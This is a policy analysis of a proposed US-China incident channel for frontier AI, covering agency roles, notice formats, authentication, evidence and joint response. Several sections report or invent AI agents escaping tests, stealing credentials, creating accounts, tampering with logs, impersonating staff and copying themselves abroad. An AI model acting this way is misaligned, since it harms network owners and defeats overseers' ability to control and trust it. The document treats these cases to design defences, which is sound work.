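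The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. A developer that must report in a day may send guesses, and a foreign government may act on them. But the Medicare email suggests that more time doesn't reliably prevent mistakes. It would be better for the developer to send a few confirmed facts within a day, then corrections as the investigation proceeds. The Forum also cautions that a reporting mandate is no substitute for the ability to respond.

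Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems are used successfully both to learn from accidents and to hold companies responsible for them, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to stay quiet. A contact point that depends on fast, frank calls from laboratories should therefore not be part of an agency that fines or prosecutes them. It also shouldn't rely on the laboratories alone. Wei and Heim note that in civil aviation, air traffic staff report wildlife collisions that are missing from the main system. Outside testers, cloud computing companies and victims could similarly add to laboratories' reports on AI incidents.

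### Which agencies should hold the line in Washington

Asia Society calls the underlying difficulty an "expertise-authority gap" because expertise in advanced models and the power to act are usually found in different parts of government. No American agency has both.

Karson and Koh would put the State Department in charge, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. State has run the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center link for decades, and its new Bureau of Emerging Threats should deal with AI models that have advanced cyber capabilities. CAISI has testing agreements with the leading American laboratories and is the government's main point of contact with them. The two officials could take their titles from the nuclear model, with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI.

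The Treasury is the obvious alternative, since Bessent negotiated the channel and the president listens to him. The table lists the main candidates, drawing on Asia Society and Karson and Koh.

| American host | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| State Department with CAISI | Experience with round-the-clock notices; access to the laboratories | Two departments must work together; CAISI has no power to compel companies |
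| Treasury | Direct access to the president; already deals with He Lifeng | Small staff; little experience of AI; ties the line to trade talks |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House | Focuses on defending networks; less weight than its rivals |
| National Security Agency | Strong technical staff and great influence | An intelligence agency that also conducts offensive cyber operations |
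| National Nuclear Security Administration | Has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024 | Expertise mainly in nuclear and radiological risks |

The State Department, working with CAISI, is the best of these options for the daily work. Beijing would struggle to believe the National Security Agency if it said an intrusion was an accident, because breaking into foreign networks is part of that agency's job. The Treasury's access to Trump is valuable, but a duty officer needs it only when an incident has to go to the leaders. Bessent could remain the channel's political sponsor and take over at that point, without his department having to staff a desk overnight.

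CAISI is the weak part of the arrangement. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he had started. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Its assessments of Chinese models also make it an awkward partner for Beijing, as Asia Society points out. These are good reasons to leave the diplomatic lead with the State Department and to assign the duties to posts rather than individuals, so that the work continues if someone is dismissed.

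### Which agencies should hold the line in Beijing

Karson and Koh's main option pairs the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, though they also consider putting the CAC in charge. The Foreign Ministry is the natural partner for the State Department and has diplomats who know the subject. The head of its arms control department, for example, co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. But the ministry has little technical expertise, and it was slow to answer the American ambassador in 2001.

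The CAC assesses AI models before their release and already receives the most serious cybersecurity reports under the 2025 measures. A Chinese desk at the CAC would often hear about an intrusion before the Foreign Ministry did. Karson and Koh add that the CAC is close to the top leadership and could pass a notice to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain.

The CAC can punish the companies it regulates, so a Chinese laboratory might hesitate to call it about an accident. It is also both a Communist Party body and a state one, and Karson and Koh recommend that it take part only in its state role. Despite these drawbacks, the CAC should run the desk, with a Foreign Ministry official as deputy, because the hardest thing to arrange in Beijing will be a contact who can find the answers to the questions they receive. To reduce the fear of punishment, the CAC could promise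 not to use a company's first call to the desk as evidence against it.

A diplomat would then lead the Washington end and a regulator the Beijing end. This mismatch matters less than it did in Geneva, where the delegations had to negotiate, because duty officers only have to exchange agreed information. Each end needs one diplomat and one specialist who can reach each other at any hour.

Other Chinese bodies also have claims to the role, including the ministries of industry, public security and state security. Asia Society finds that Beijing still has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. Washington should ask Beijing to name one office and to settle privately which bodies back it, rather than wait for one to gain that authority or try to choose among them.

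### Duty hours and deputies

Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so a message sent in the middle of one capital's working day arrives in the middle of the other's night. Both desks therefore have to be staffed at all hours. Covering one seat 168 hours a week takes at least five people, allowing for leave and illness. Having both a diplomat and an AI specialist on every shift would take ten or more.

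It would be cheaper to add the AI line to an existing watch, such as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center's, and keep a specialist on call who must respond within half an hour. The watch officer could acknowledge the message while the specialist got to a secure telephone. This would work while incidents are rare, and the governments could add a permanent specialist if notices increased.

Each head of desk also needs a deputy with the same power to send a notice. Services Australia lost a weekend between reading the email and starting to check it, and a desk could lose as much time if its only authorised official were on a flight. The governments should exchange lists of posts as well as names, and test the contact numbers regularly.

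### Sending a notice without political clearance

Officials who must ask permission before every message will often miss a 24-hour deadline. Many of the health offices that Anema and colleagues surveyed needed such permission. The Chinese habit of saying nothing until the leadership has decided could take longer still. Both governments can deal with this beforehand, by agreeing what a duty officer may do alone:

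- acknowledge a message from the other side;
- ask whether the other side recognises a set of computer addresses or a pattern of activity;
- send a preliminary notice, in an agreed form, about an incident that meets the test.

More senior officials would still decide whether to accuse a state, release a company's logs or commit the government to any action. The desk would copy ministers on each notice to give them time to prepare a public statement. In September the Australian minister's staff worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready.

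Ministers and intelligence agencies will object that a duty officer could give away something sensitive. For example, if American investigators suspected that a Chinese spy had tampered with a model that later ran out of control, they would not want a junior official to alert Beijing. The rules could let a named senior official delay a notice for up to 12 hours by giving written reasons. Otherwise the notice would go out, even if the official failed to answer. Under most present arrangements, an official's failure to answer stops the message.

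Beijing may find the arrangement harder to accept than Washington would. Unless the top leadership had given written authority well before any incident, a Chinese duty officer would have good reason not to use the power. Even if Beijing delegated only the authority to acknowledge messages and pass on questions, that would still be worth having.

### Whether to wait for better reporting at home

The Medicare case supports Triolo's view that both countries first need domestic reporting systems. Even with a perfect line to Canberra, Washington could not have warned it until OpenAI discovered what its model had done, up to 54 days after the breach. Unreliable reporting could also do harm. If Beijing discovered an intrusion and had received no notice, it might suspect Washington of hiding the incident when American officials didn't know about it.

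Karson and Koh accept that poor information at home could cause misunderstandings, but they would start work on the channel now because setting it up will take time, AI capabilities are advancing quickly, and a voluntary line costs little. If states wait for mature reporting systems, they might have to improvise during a crisis.

Their argument is stronger, mainly because information does not come only from developers. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI did. A Chinese victim in Hugging Face's position could use the desk to ask Washington whether any American laboratory recognised the activity, and CAISI could ask the laboratories that night. That would help even if the United States never passed a reporting law. The governments can also reduce the risk that silence is misread by stating in the agreement that a missing notice does not show that the other side knew about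 the incident.

New reporting laws will take longer. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and OpenAI told the October hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting. Until such laws exist, the US and Chinese governments could each give their largest developers the desk's telephone number and ask them for a number that somebody will answer at any hour.

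## Writing a notice that the other government can check

A notice about an AI incident should help the other country's engineers find and stop the agents, and give that country's leaders some reason to believe that nobody ordered an attack. The same details can do both if the recipient can check them against its own records.

### What existing forms offer

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a government to first report what happened, when and where, and then promptly supply more details, including the facility involved, the "assumed or established" cause and the protective measures taken. The government only has to supply the data it has at that moment, so it may not delay because its information is incomplete. It must keep supplementing the data until the emergency ends and, as far as is reasonably practicable,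 answer the affected state's questions promptly.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) runs an online system that governments use to warn each other of industrial accidents. According to UNECE's *Industrial Accident Notification System Manual*, a contact point sends a single early warning per incident. It then sends information reports, each with its own serial number, or cancels the warning. The recipient confirms receipt and can ask questions in a discussion thread under the report. A channel for AI incidents could use almost the same structure.

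The OECD has designed a form specifically for AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and its developer are optional. The form would make a poor emergency message, though it may suit a public database for learning from past harm. It also has no separate field for whether the system is still active, how to recognise its traffic, how sure the sender is or when to expect more news.

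Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, are turning the OECD list into a formal standard. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft with 36 data elements in five categories, the largest of which covers the incident and its harm. The drafters have compared it with formats from medicine, consumer safety and cybersecurity, including the CVE catalogue of known software flaws. The target date is October 2027, and the standard will not specify who reports, to whom or when. Karson and Koh would base a shared US-China template on such work, along with the AI Incident Database and a harm taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has also proposed standard components for incident reports.

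These vocabularies would be most useful in the monthly summaries. For an urgent notice, network defenders have a better habit to copy. They send each other "indicators of compromise", such as the addresses, account names and file fingerprints that an intruder used, so that the recipient can search its own logs for them. (A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code.)

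### The first notice

The form below fits on one page. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) because the time difference between Washington and Beijing changes when US daylight saving time starts and ends.

| Field | What the sender enters |
|---|---|
| Reference and status | Serial number; real incident or drill; first notice, update, closing message or withdrawal |
| Origin | Who was running the AI system, and for what purpose |
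| Times | When the activity began, when the operator discovered it and when the desk sent the notice |
| Systems affected | Names or network addresses of computers in the recipient's country |
| What the AI system is doing | Observed actions, such as logging in, copying or changing files, or sending commands to equipment |
| Still active? | Yes, no or unknown, with the time of the last observed action |
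| How to recognise its traffic | Source addresses, account names, file fingerprints, distinctive text in its requests |
| Steps taken | What the sender has switched off, blocked or preserved |
| Urgent requests | Anything the recipient should do, or avoid doing, before the next message |
| Confidence | Confirmed, probable or unconfirmed for each main statement, and the record behind it |
| Next update | A fixed time, even if there may be nothing new to report |

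The sender writes "unknown" where it has no answer, because an empty field could mean that nobody has looked. Services Australia had a similar problem with OpenAI's first email, which reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. "No evidence" can mean that staff searched complete logs and found nothing, or that they hadn't searched yet. The form should make the sender choose between "checked, none found" and "not yet checked".

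The sender should also report what the agents did and leave out characterisations. In autumn 2026 the AI research company Transluce reported failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada and a civil rights data system at the US Department of Education, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-агенты пытались взломать правительственные сайты США и Канады*. OpenAI described the same reports as concerning attempts to reach "publicly available" information on Canadian government sites. It gave Canadian officials some preliminary information, according to 444.hu's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026), which cites Reuters. Both descriptions could be true, since an agent may try to hack a site to get data that anyone could have downloaded. A Canadian engineer would learn more from a list of the requests the agents sent, with times, than from either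 description.

### Updates, corrections and the closing message

An update starts with corrections, because the recipient may already have acted on a mistake. The sender quotes the earlier statement, replaces it and explains how it found the error. It then reports newly affected computers, new ways to recognise the agents, whether any are still active, which countermeasures worked and when it will send the next message. One update every four hours would be reasonable while agents are active, and one a day afterwards.

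If the sender concludes that the agents belonged to someone else, it withdraws the notice and gives its reasons. The recipient keeps the withdrawn notice on file, since the second identification may be wrong too.

The closing message should contain:

- the time the last agent stopped, and how the sender checked;
- everything the agents are known to have copied, changed or left behind, including new accounts and dormant programs;
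- what has become of the copied data;
- the cause, as far as anyone has established it, and what remains unknown;
- how long both sides will keep their logs, and who will answer later questions.

In the UNECE system, a contact point cannot add to a report after marking it as final. AI desks should be able to reopen a closed incident under its old number, because further activity may come to light later. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes research that found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. The research also suggested that agents might still have been active in the preceding weeks, long after OpenAI had disclosed the July intrusion.

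### Authentication, translation and backup routes

Somebody will eventually try to forge a notice. The agents that probed Epoch AI in October posed as its staff. A false message that an attack was over could do more damage than a false alarm. Each desk should sign its messages digitally. The sender's computer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text, and the recipient checks it with a matching public key that officials exchanged in person. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone holding the secret key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. The recipient of a first notice should also call back, using a number from the agreed list and never one given in the message.

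Nuclear regulators already take similar precautions. The IAEA withholds its emergency contact details from the public to keep the lines free for emergencies. Its incident website issues only information that the reporting country has authenticated, and it can alert officials by text, email or fax, according to World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications*. An AI desk could also use ordinary text messages, as long as the messages contained only an alert that a notice was waiting.

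Translation will cause delays unless the two governments do most of it beforehand. UNECE provides its standard text and templates in English, French and Russian, but does not translate what officers type. An English-Chinese form should therefore rely heavily on tick boxes with agreed wording. Network addresses, fingerprints and UTC times need no translation. For other free text, each desk can write in its own language and leave the translation to the recipient, as on the Moscow hotline.

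Even simple words need definitions. An American engineer might write that the agents are "contained" when they can no longer spread but are still running, and a Chinese reader might take this to mean that they have stopped. The tick boxes should offer "stopped", "running but cut off" and "running".

The backup routes must not depend on any system the agents could have reached along with the main line. In July, OpenAI's agents targeted the company's credentials and internal network, so a backup that shares a login system or cloud provider with the main line offers little protection. If the other desk hasn't acknowledged a notice within 15 minutes, the sender should telephone and read it aloud. If nobody answers, an embassy duty officer can deliver a signed paper copy. The leaders' hotline and the Defense Telephone Link could carry a one-line request to check the AI desk.

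Regular drills would show whether all this works. UNECE's system has a test mode with the same functions as the real one, but in green instead of blue. A drill involving a power grid needs a much more conspicuous label, preferably on every line of the message, because an officer may forward only part of it.

### An example: agents in a Chinese power company

This example is invented. A Californian company is using a simulated grid to test how well an AI agent can find weaknesses in electricity software. The agent escapes from the simulation, finds a contractor's password and enters the network of a regional power company in China. The Chinese company hasn't noticed. The American desk sends this notice at 2:30 a.m. in Washington, which is mid-afternoon in Beijing.

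| Field | Notice |
|---|---|
| Reference and status | US-CN 2027-004. REAL INCIDENT. First notice. |
| Origin | AI agent under test at a company in California. Neither the company nor the US government authorised access to any network in China. |
| Times | Began March 9, 2027, 02:10 UTC. Company discovered it at 05:35. Notice sent at 07:30. |
| Systems affected | Maintenance server at 203.0.113.40. Possibly a second machine at 203.0.113.52. |
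| What the AI system is doing | Logged in with a contractor's password. Copied 214 files, including network diagrams, to a rented server. At 04:22 created a file named "grid_notes_7" on the maintenance server. Commands to switching equipment: not yet fully checked, none found so far. |
| Still active? | Unknown. Company stopped 11 copies of the agent at 05:50. One copy is missing; last seen at 05:31. |
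| How to recognise its traffic | Connections from 198.51.100.16 to 198.51.100.23; account "svc-maint2"; the text "eval-run-88" in its requests. |
| Steps taken | Company has halted the test and preserved its logs. Hosting provider is freezing the rented server. |
| Urgent requests | Disable the account, block the addresses and keep your logs. |
| Confidence | Login, file and times: confirmed, from network records. Number of copies: probable, from the agent's transcripts. Statement on authorisation: you cannot check this from your logs. |
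| Withheld | How the agent left the test [unpatched flaw]. Standard exclusions: model weights, intelligence sources. |
| Next update | 09:30 UTC, or at once if the missing copy acts. |

An engineer at the power company can test the notice within minutes by looking for a login to the maintenance server at 02:10 and a file created there at 04:22. If both are in the logs, the sender knows what the agent did. If the times are off by hours or the account doesn't exist, the notice or somebody's records are wrong.

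The match doesn't prove that the intrusion was an accident, since an attacker would know the same details. The stronger evidence is that Washington gave up the password, the addresses and the advantage of surprise while the Chinese company still suspected nothing.

### What to withhold

Officials drafting a notice at night should not have to work out for themselves which facts are secret. The two governments can agree in advance on a list of the kinds of facts that notices leave out, and print it on every notice. Because the list is always the same, it reveals nothing about the particular case, which matters most for intelligence sources.

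| Withheld | Why | What the recipient gets instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with a copy could run the model; blocking the agents doesn't require one | Ways to recognise the agents and a short account of what they can do |
| Unpatched flaws | Somebody could exploit them before the software maker issues a repair | The machine or service to disconnect, then details once a repair is out |
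| Intelligence sources | The other side could close them, or learn that its networks were already under surveillance | Facts that the company's or hosting provider's records support independently |
| Full transcripts and test tasks | They may contain attack methods, trade secrets and details of other victims | Extracts about this victim, in a later update |
| Contents of copied files | More people would see the victim's secrets | File names and fingerprints |

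Unpatched flaws create a conflict between warning the other government and protecting one's own networks. In the example, the agent entered the Chinese network with a stolen password, and the flaw it used to leave the test was in American software on an American network. Suppose instead that it had entered through an unknown flaw in control software that American utilities also run. If Washington explained the flaw, Chinese intelligence could use it against those utilities, but if Washington said nothing, the Chinese company would stay exposed. Washington could protect the company in the meantime by telling it which service to switch off, although a skilled engineer could use that hint to search for the flaw. Washington should therefore tell the software maker at the same time as the Chinese desk, so that the flaw can be patched quickly.

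Some existing proposals would have governments disclose too much, or the wrong things. The OECD form has an optional field for steps to reproduce the incident. That makes sense for a faulty chatbot, but here it would give the other government instructions for breaking into a power company. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would include a model card, the developer's summary of what a model is for and how it performed in tests. An unreleased research model may not have one, and nobody needs it in the first hours.

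The nuclear Convention lets a government provide information in confidence, and UNECE lets a sender restrict a report to chosen countries. AI notices should have the same protections. But Washington and Beijing should each assume that the other's intelligence services will read everything they send.

### How much should a notice change the recipient's mind?

During the tensions of 2020, General Mark Milley reportedly told his Chinese counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time" (quoted in Ruhl). The call seems to have helped. But a country planning a surprise attack could offer the same reassurance, so the words alone are weak evidence that no attack is coming.

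Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how weak a message can be as evidence of an accident. It compares how probable the message would be after an accident with how probable it would be after an attack. The numbers here are illustrative because nobody has data on how often states send such messages.

Suppose that the victim's government starts with even odds, 50 per cent accident and 50 per cent attack. A government whose company had an accident issues a bare denial ("this was not an attack") with probability 0.9. A government that did attack issues one with probability 0.6, and otherwise stays silent. After a denial, the probability of an accident is:

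(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60 per cent

Now suppose that a checkable warning arrives before the victim has noticed anything. After an accident this happens with probability 0.5, because developers often discover their agents' behaviour too late. After an attack it happens with probability 0.02, because the attacker would be throwing away its access. The calculation becomes:

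(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.25 ÷ 0.26 = 96 per cent

After an accident, the warning is less common than the denial, but it is much better evidence of an accident because it is so rare after an attack. The warning is 25 times as likely after an accident as after an attack, while the denial is only one and a half times as likely.

States might learn to fake such warnings once they saw rivals believe them. The table shows how quickly warnings would then lose value for a government that initially puts the chance of an accident at 50 per cent, and for a more suspicious one that puts it at only 20 per cent.

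| Probability that an attacker sends a checkable early warning | Belief in an accident, starting from 50% | Belief in an accident, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 86% |
| 10% | 83% | 56% |
| 25% | 67% | 33% |
| 33% | 60% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |

If a third of attackers faked a warning, a warning would be no better evidence than a bare denial, and at 50 per cent it would be no evidence at all. An attacker loses least by faking a warning when it has already copied what it wanted or has a second, hidden way in. The recipient should therefore ask what the sender gave up by sending the warning. A notice that exposes an intruder in its first hour is more credible than one that arrives after a month of copying.

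An attacker also gives up less by sending a late notice, because the victim has already found the intruder. If a detailed but late notice had a probability of 0.6 after an accident and 0.2 after an attack, receiving one would raise the victim's belief that the incident was an accident from 50 to 75 per cent. A late notice is still better evidence than a denial, and it would be the best available after an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim noticed first.

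The lack of an early warning also counts as evidence. With the original numbers, the victim receives no early warning in half of accidents and 98 per cent of attacks, so silence lowers its belief that the incident was an accident from 50 to 34 per cent. If better monitoring raised the chance of a warning after an accident to 90 per cent, silence would lower that belief to 9 per cent. A government whose laboratory failed to notice what its own agents were doing would then look guiltier than it would today. Analysts on both sides will draw this inference even if the agreement says that a missing notice proves nothing.

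### Attacks that a state calls accidents

Hackers with links to China are suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to enter several American agencies' systems, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. HotNews.ro's *Sistemele informatice ale mai multor agenţii americane, sparte cu instrumente AI* repeats a New York Times report that cites American officials. The Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing opposes hacking and the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China. Artex is open-source, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, so finding it on a network does little to identify the user. If Beijing reported a real accident soon after such an episode, American officials would probably start by putting the chance that the report was true nearer to 20 per cent than to 50.

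A state that disguised an attack as a loss-of-control incident would have to keep its story consistent with records it doesn't control. The recipient can check whether the agents stopped when the sender said they had, whether their targets make sense for the supposed test, and whether its own search finds intrusions the notice omitted. An omission doesn't prove deception, since honest developers also give incomplete accounts, as Nolan's article shows. A backdoor that still worked after the closing message would be much harder to explain.

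Evidence from before the incident would help more. Ruhl suggests that an AI agreement could include advance notice of major training runs, modelled on a 1971 US-Soviet agreement that covered both nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. Laboratories would dislike announcing their tests to a rival, but before a risky test they could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the test plan with the other country's desk, which could not read the plan from it. If an accident followed, the laboratory would release the plan, and the other side would compute the fingerprint again to confirm that the plan existed before the test and had not changed.

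An attacker could also deposit a false plan, but it would have to do so before the attack and then keep its operation within that plan, which would rule out a good deal of useful spying. Sealed plans would make deception take more work, and I expect them to be more effective against an excuse improvised after discovery than against an intelligence service that plans ahead.

### When the developer's records are wrong

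An honest sender may also rely on false records. In July, some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs and made it look as though they were running one command while running another. A notice based only on the agents' own transcripts could give a foreign government similarly false information.

The remedy is to compare records that different parties keep. The developer has the transcripts, the hosting provider has records of network connections, and the victim has the logs of its own machines. An agent that can rewrite its transcript may have no access to the other two. The example notice marks the login times, which come from network records, as confirmed, and the number of copies, which comes from the transcripts, as only probable. Developers can also deposit hourly fingerprints of their logs, which would expose later alterations but not entries that were false when the agent first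 wrote them.

The recipient can test the sender by asking about a detail the notice left out, such as the size of the file created at 04:22. Someone who had only heard about the intrusion couldn't answer reliably. The nuclear Convention's duty to respond to requests for further information is a good model.

Tactics alone are weaker evidence of an intrusion's source than records. Transluce noticed that the attempts on American and Canadian sites resembled earlier activity that it had linked to OpenAI, but it could not confidently attribute them to the company. Kommersant adds that shared techniques do not uniquely identify a source. A government that recognised a laboratory's techniques in an intrusion would therefore have grounds only to send a query.

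### Does a notice admit liability?

A company's lawyers will worry that a notice could be used as evidence against the company in a lawsuit. California has already sued OpenAI, and a Chinese power company with a damaged network might want compensation. Lawyers who insisted on reviewing every word could easily use up the 24 hours.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* recommends reporting that is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. That would encourage companies to report incidents, but a complete exemption from punishment would also protect a laboratory that had ignored repeated warnings. It would be better to protect only the notice, so that the conduct it describes can still be investigated. The agreement could provide that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility and that neither government will use it as evidence against the sender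 or the company. The power company could still sue using its own logs. The two governments may need legislation to make these protections apply in private lawsuits.

The nuclear Convention requires the sender to give the assumed or established cause of an accident. It has no article on liability and leaves compensation to other rules.

### Can the channel stay out of attribution?

Karson and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and exclude attribution, intelligence exchange and wider disputes about AI governance. This limit makes sense because an argument about guilt could stop engineers from exchanging the addresses they need to block, and Beijing has withdrawn from a cyber working group over American accusations before.

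Taken literally, the rule would prevent any useful notice. A useful notice has to name the system and the organisation responsible, as the example does in its second line, and naming them is attribution. Even an anonymous warning that "an AI agent" was in the power company's network would raise the question of how Washington knew. A query also involves attribution, because asking Beijing whether it recognises some addresses implies that the intruder may be Chinese.

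Governments could keep to a narrower rule, under which each identifies systems run from its own territory and supplies the evidence for that identification. Each could also ask whether the other side recognised particular activity, and would include an agreed statement that the question is not an accusation. Neither would use the technical channel to accuse any other state of ordering anything. Questions of intent would go to the political channel, where leaders can also say what they will do about it. The dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose includes consultation and review after an incident, when specialists could return to disputed causes with complete logs and less urgency.

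This division will be hard to maintain when the technical evidence points to a state. Suppose the Chinese engineers in the example found a second intruder that was using the same contractor's password and had been copying files for a year. They would suspect that American intelligence had been there first and that the AI test was a cover story. The American duty officer would probably know nothing about it and could not safely discuss it anyway. At best, the desks could keep exchanging facts about the missing copy of the agent while the accusation went to the leaders. It is doubtful that Beijing would let its desk continue, and no wording in the agreement can guarantee that it would.

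## Stopping the incident without provoking retaliation

After one government notifies the other of an incident, the two need each other's help to stop the agents, but neither has publicly promised any. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions alerts in its account of Bessent's November speech, but no joint response.

### The power company, hour by hour

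In the invented power-company example, the American desk sends its notice at 07:30 UTC, with one copy of the agent still missing. The next four hours might go like this.

| Time (UTC) | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 07:38 | Beijing desk | Acknowledges the notice, calls back on the agreed number and telephones the power company |
| 08:00 | Both desks | Inform their ministers, because the agent has reached a service on which lives depend |
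| 08:05 | Power company | Finds the login and file described in the notice; saves the server's memory and logs, then disables the stolen account and blocks the listed addresses |
| 08:20 | Power company | Disconnects its maintenance network from the outside and sends staff to work the switches by hand |
| 08:40 | Californian AI company | Traces the missing copy to a rented machine in Singapore, where it is using a stolen account at a second American AI company |
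| 08:50 | Second AI company | Cancels the account |
| 08:55 | Both desks | Ask Singapore to have the machine frozen |
| 09:15 | Ministers | Speak by telephone; Washington says that nobody ordered the intrusion and that it will not use the copied files |
| 09:30 | American desk | Sends its first update, with a correction: there were 13 copies, so two were missing |
| 10:20 | Singapore hosting company | Pauses the machine and saves its contents |
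| 11:10 | Power company | Finds the last copy's program on a second server, set to restart at midnight, and disables it; finishes checking the switching equipment and finds no commands |

An agent consists of a model, which usually needs specialised chips, and a much smaller control program, which sends text to the model and carries out its replies as commands. The control program can run almost anywhere, but it does nothing intelligent without a model. When the Californian company halted its test at 05:50, it stopped every copy that still relied on its model. The copy in Singapore had already switched to another company's model, so only that company could cut it off.

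Developers should stop a suspicious test first and investigate afterwards. On June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents using a message board to move through its network. Axios reported that the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

Shutting down AI agents can take days, even inside one company that needs nobody's permission. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in the first hours of July 20 responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research models responsible, but on July 29 they shut down another version from the same family, which they had missed.

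### Which steps need another country's help

| Step | Who can do it | What they need from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | Its developer | Nothing |
| Cancel accounts and passwords | Whoever issued them | A list of the ones the agents used |
| Disconnect the affected network | Its owner | Nothing |
| Search the network for other copies | Its owner | Ways to recognise the agents; consent if foreign engineers are to take part |
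| Freeze a rented machine in a third country | The hosting company | A request through that country's government, or directly to the company |
| Exchange evidence | Whoever holds the records | Permission for each record that crosses a border |

Third countries will often be involved. In July, OpenAI's agents stored stolen credentials in an outside user's account with a company OpenAI does not name. They also used another customer's application on the cloud platform Modal to reach Hugging Face. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes how an incident in one country can come from a model developed in a second and running in a third.

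A hosting company can usually suspend a customer within minutes for breaking its terms of service, but giving a foreign government the contents of the customer's machine may require a court order. Washington and Beijing should therefore ask for a freeze immediately and negotiate access to the contents later. They could also agree in advance on contacts in the countries with the most data centres. Chatham House suggests that the UN's technology office could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents and activate them without waiting for states to reach a consensus. Such a protocol would help to find the right official in a country such as Singapore, but it would not give anyone the legal power to seize a server.

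Engineers should save evidence before they clean up, as the power company does at 08:05. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from the outside account. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a customer worried about its own data. If the companies had compared addresses and account names then, they might have found the connection sooner.

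The model is also evidence. If the developer seals a copy instead of deleting it, investigators can later run it to test the developer's explanation. Fortune reported that OpenAI has "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" its research prototype.

### Countermeasures that look like a second attack

At 05:50 the Californian company's engineers know the stolen password. They could log in to the Chinese server and delete the agent's files before anyone had drafted a notice. In the power company's logs, this would look like the intruder returning to destroy the evidence. China's security services might be similarly tempted to break into the rented American server to delete the copied network diagrams, and the hosting company would then report a Chinese state intrusion.

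Both governments should follow a simple rule: each acts only on machines in its own territory and asks for help with the rest. They should apply it to companies as well as to military and intelligence units. Defenders also do things at home that can alarm people abroad, such as probing a suspicious foreign address to see whether it responds, or cutting off all traffic from a foreign data centre. Each desk should announce such measures before they start, or within minutes if there is no time. In the example, Beijing could send this message at 08:20:

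> We are using only 192.0.2.10 to test whether 198.51.100.16 to 198.51.100.23 still respond. We will not log in. We are also blocking all traffic from the hosting company that owns the addresses we are testing. Both measures end at 20:00 UTC unless we extend them.

The American desk can pass this to the hosting company, whose staff will then recognise the probes. The end time matters because people forget to lift temporary measures, and a block that is still in place a month later may look like a trade restriction. If the American side sees probes from any other Chinese address, it asks about them before responding.

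Announcing countermeasures could let a hostile intelligence service hide its own activity among the announced probes, so the recipient should keep its monitoring on and treat anything outside the stated limits as unexplained. Beijing would also reveal to a rival that a power company had disconnected part of its network and was working by hand. It could leave out the manual work, which has no effect on American computers.

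### What American officials did in a RAND exercise

The best public evidence on how officials might respond to a rogue AI comes from an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports the results. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

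In the exercise's opening scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories.

The players' advice depended on whether they blamed China or a rogue AI for the attack. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They recognised that they could hardly do both, because a government that had mobilised against China would find it hard to ask for its help.

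Players also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In all four runs, players said it would help to have a back channel to China already in place. They also doubted that the US government could shut down selected systems, because it did not know which ones were most at risk or how to reach the companies that ran them.

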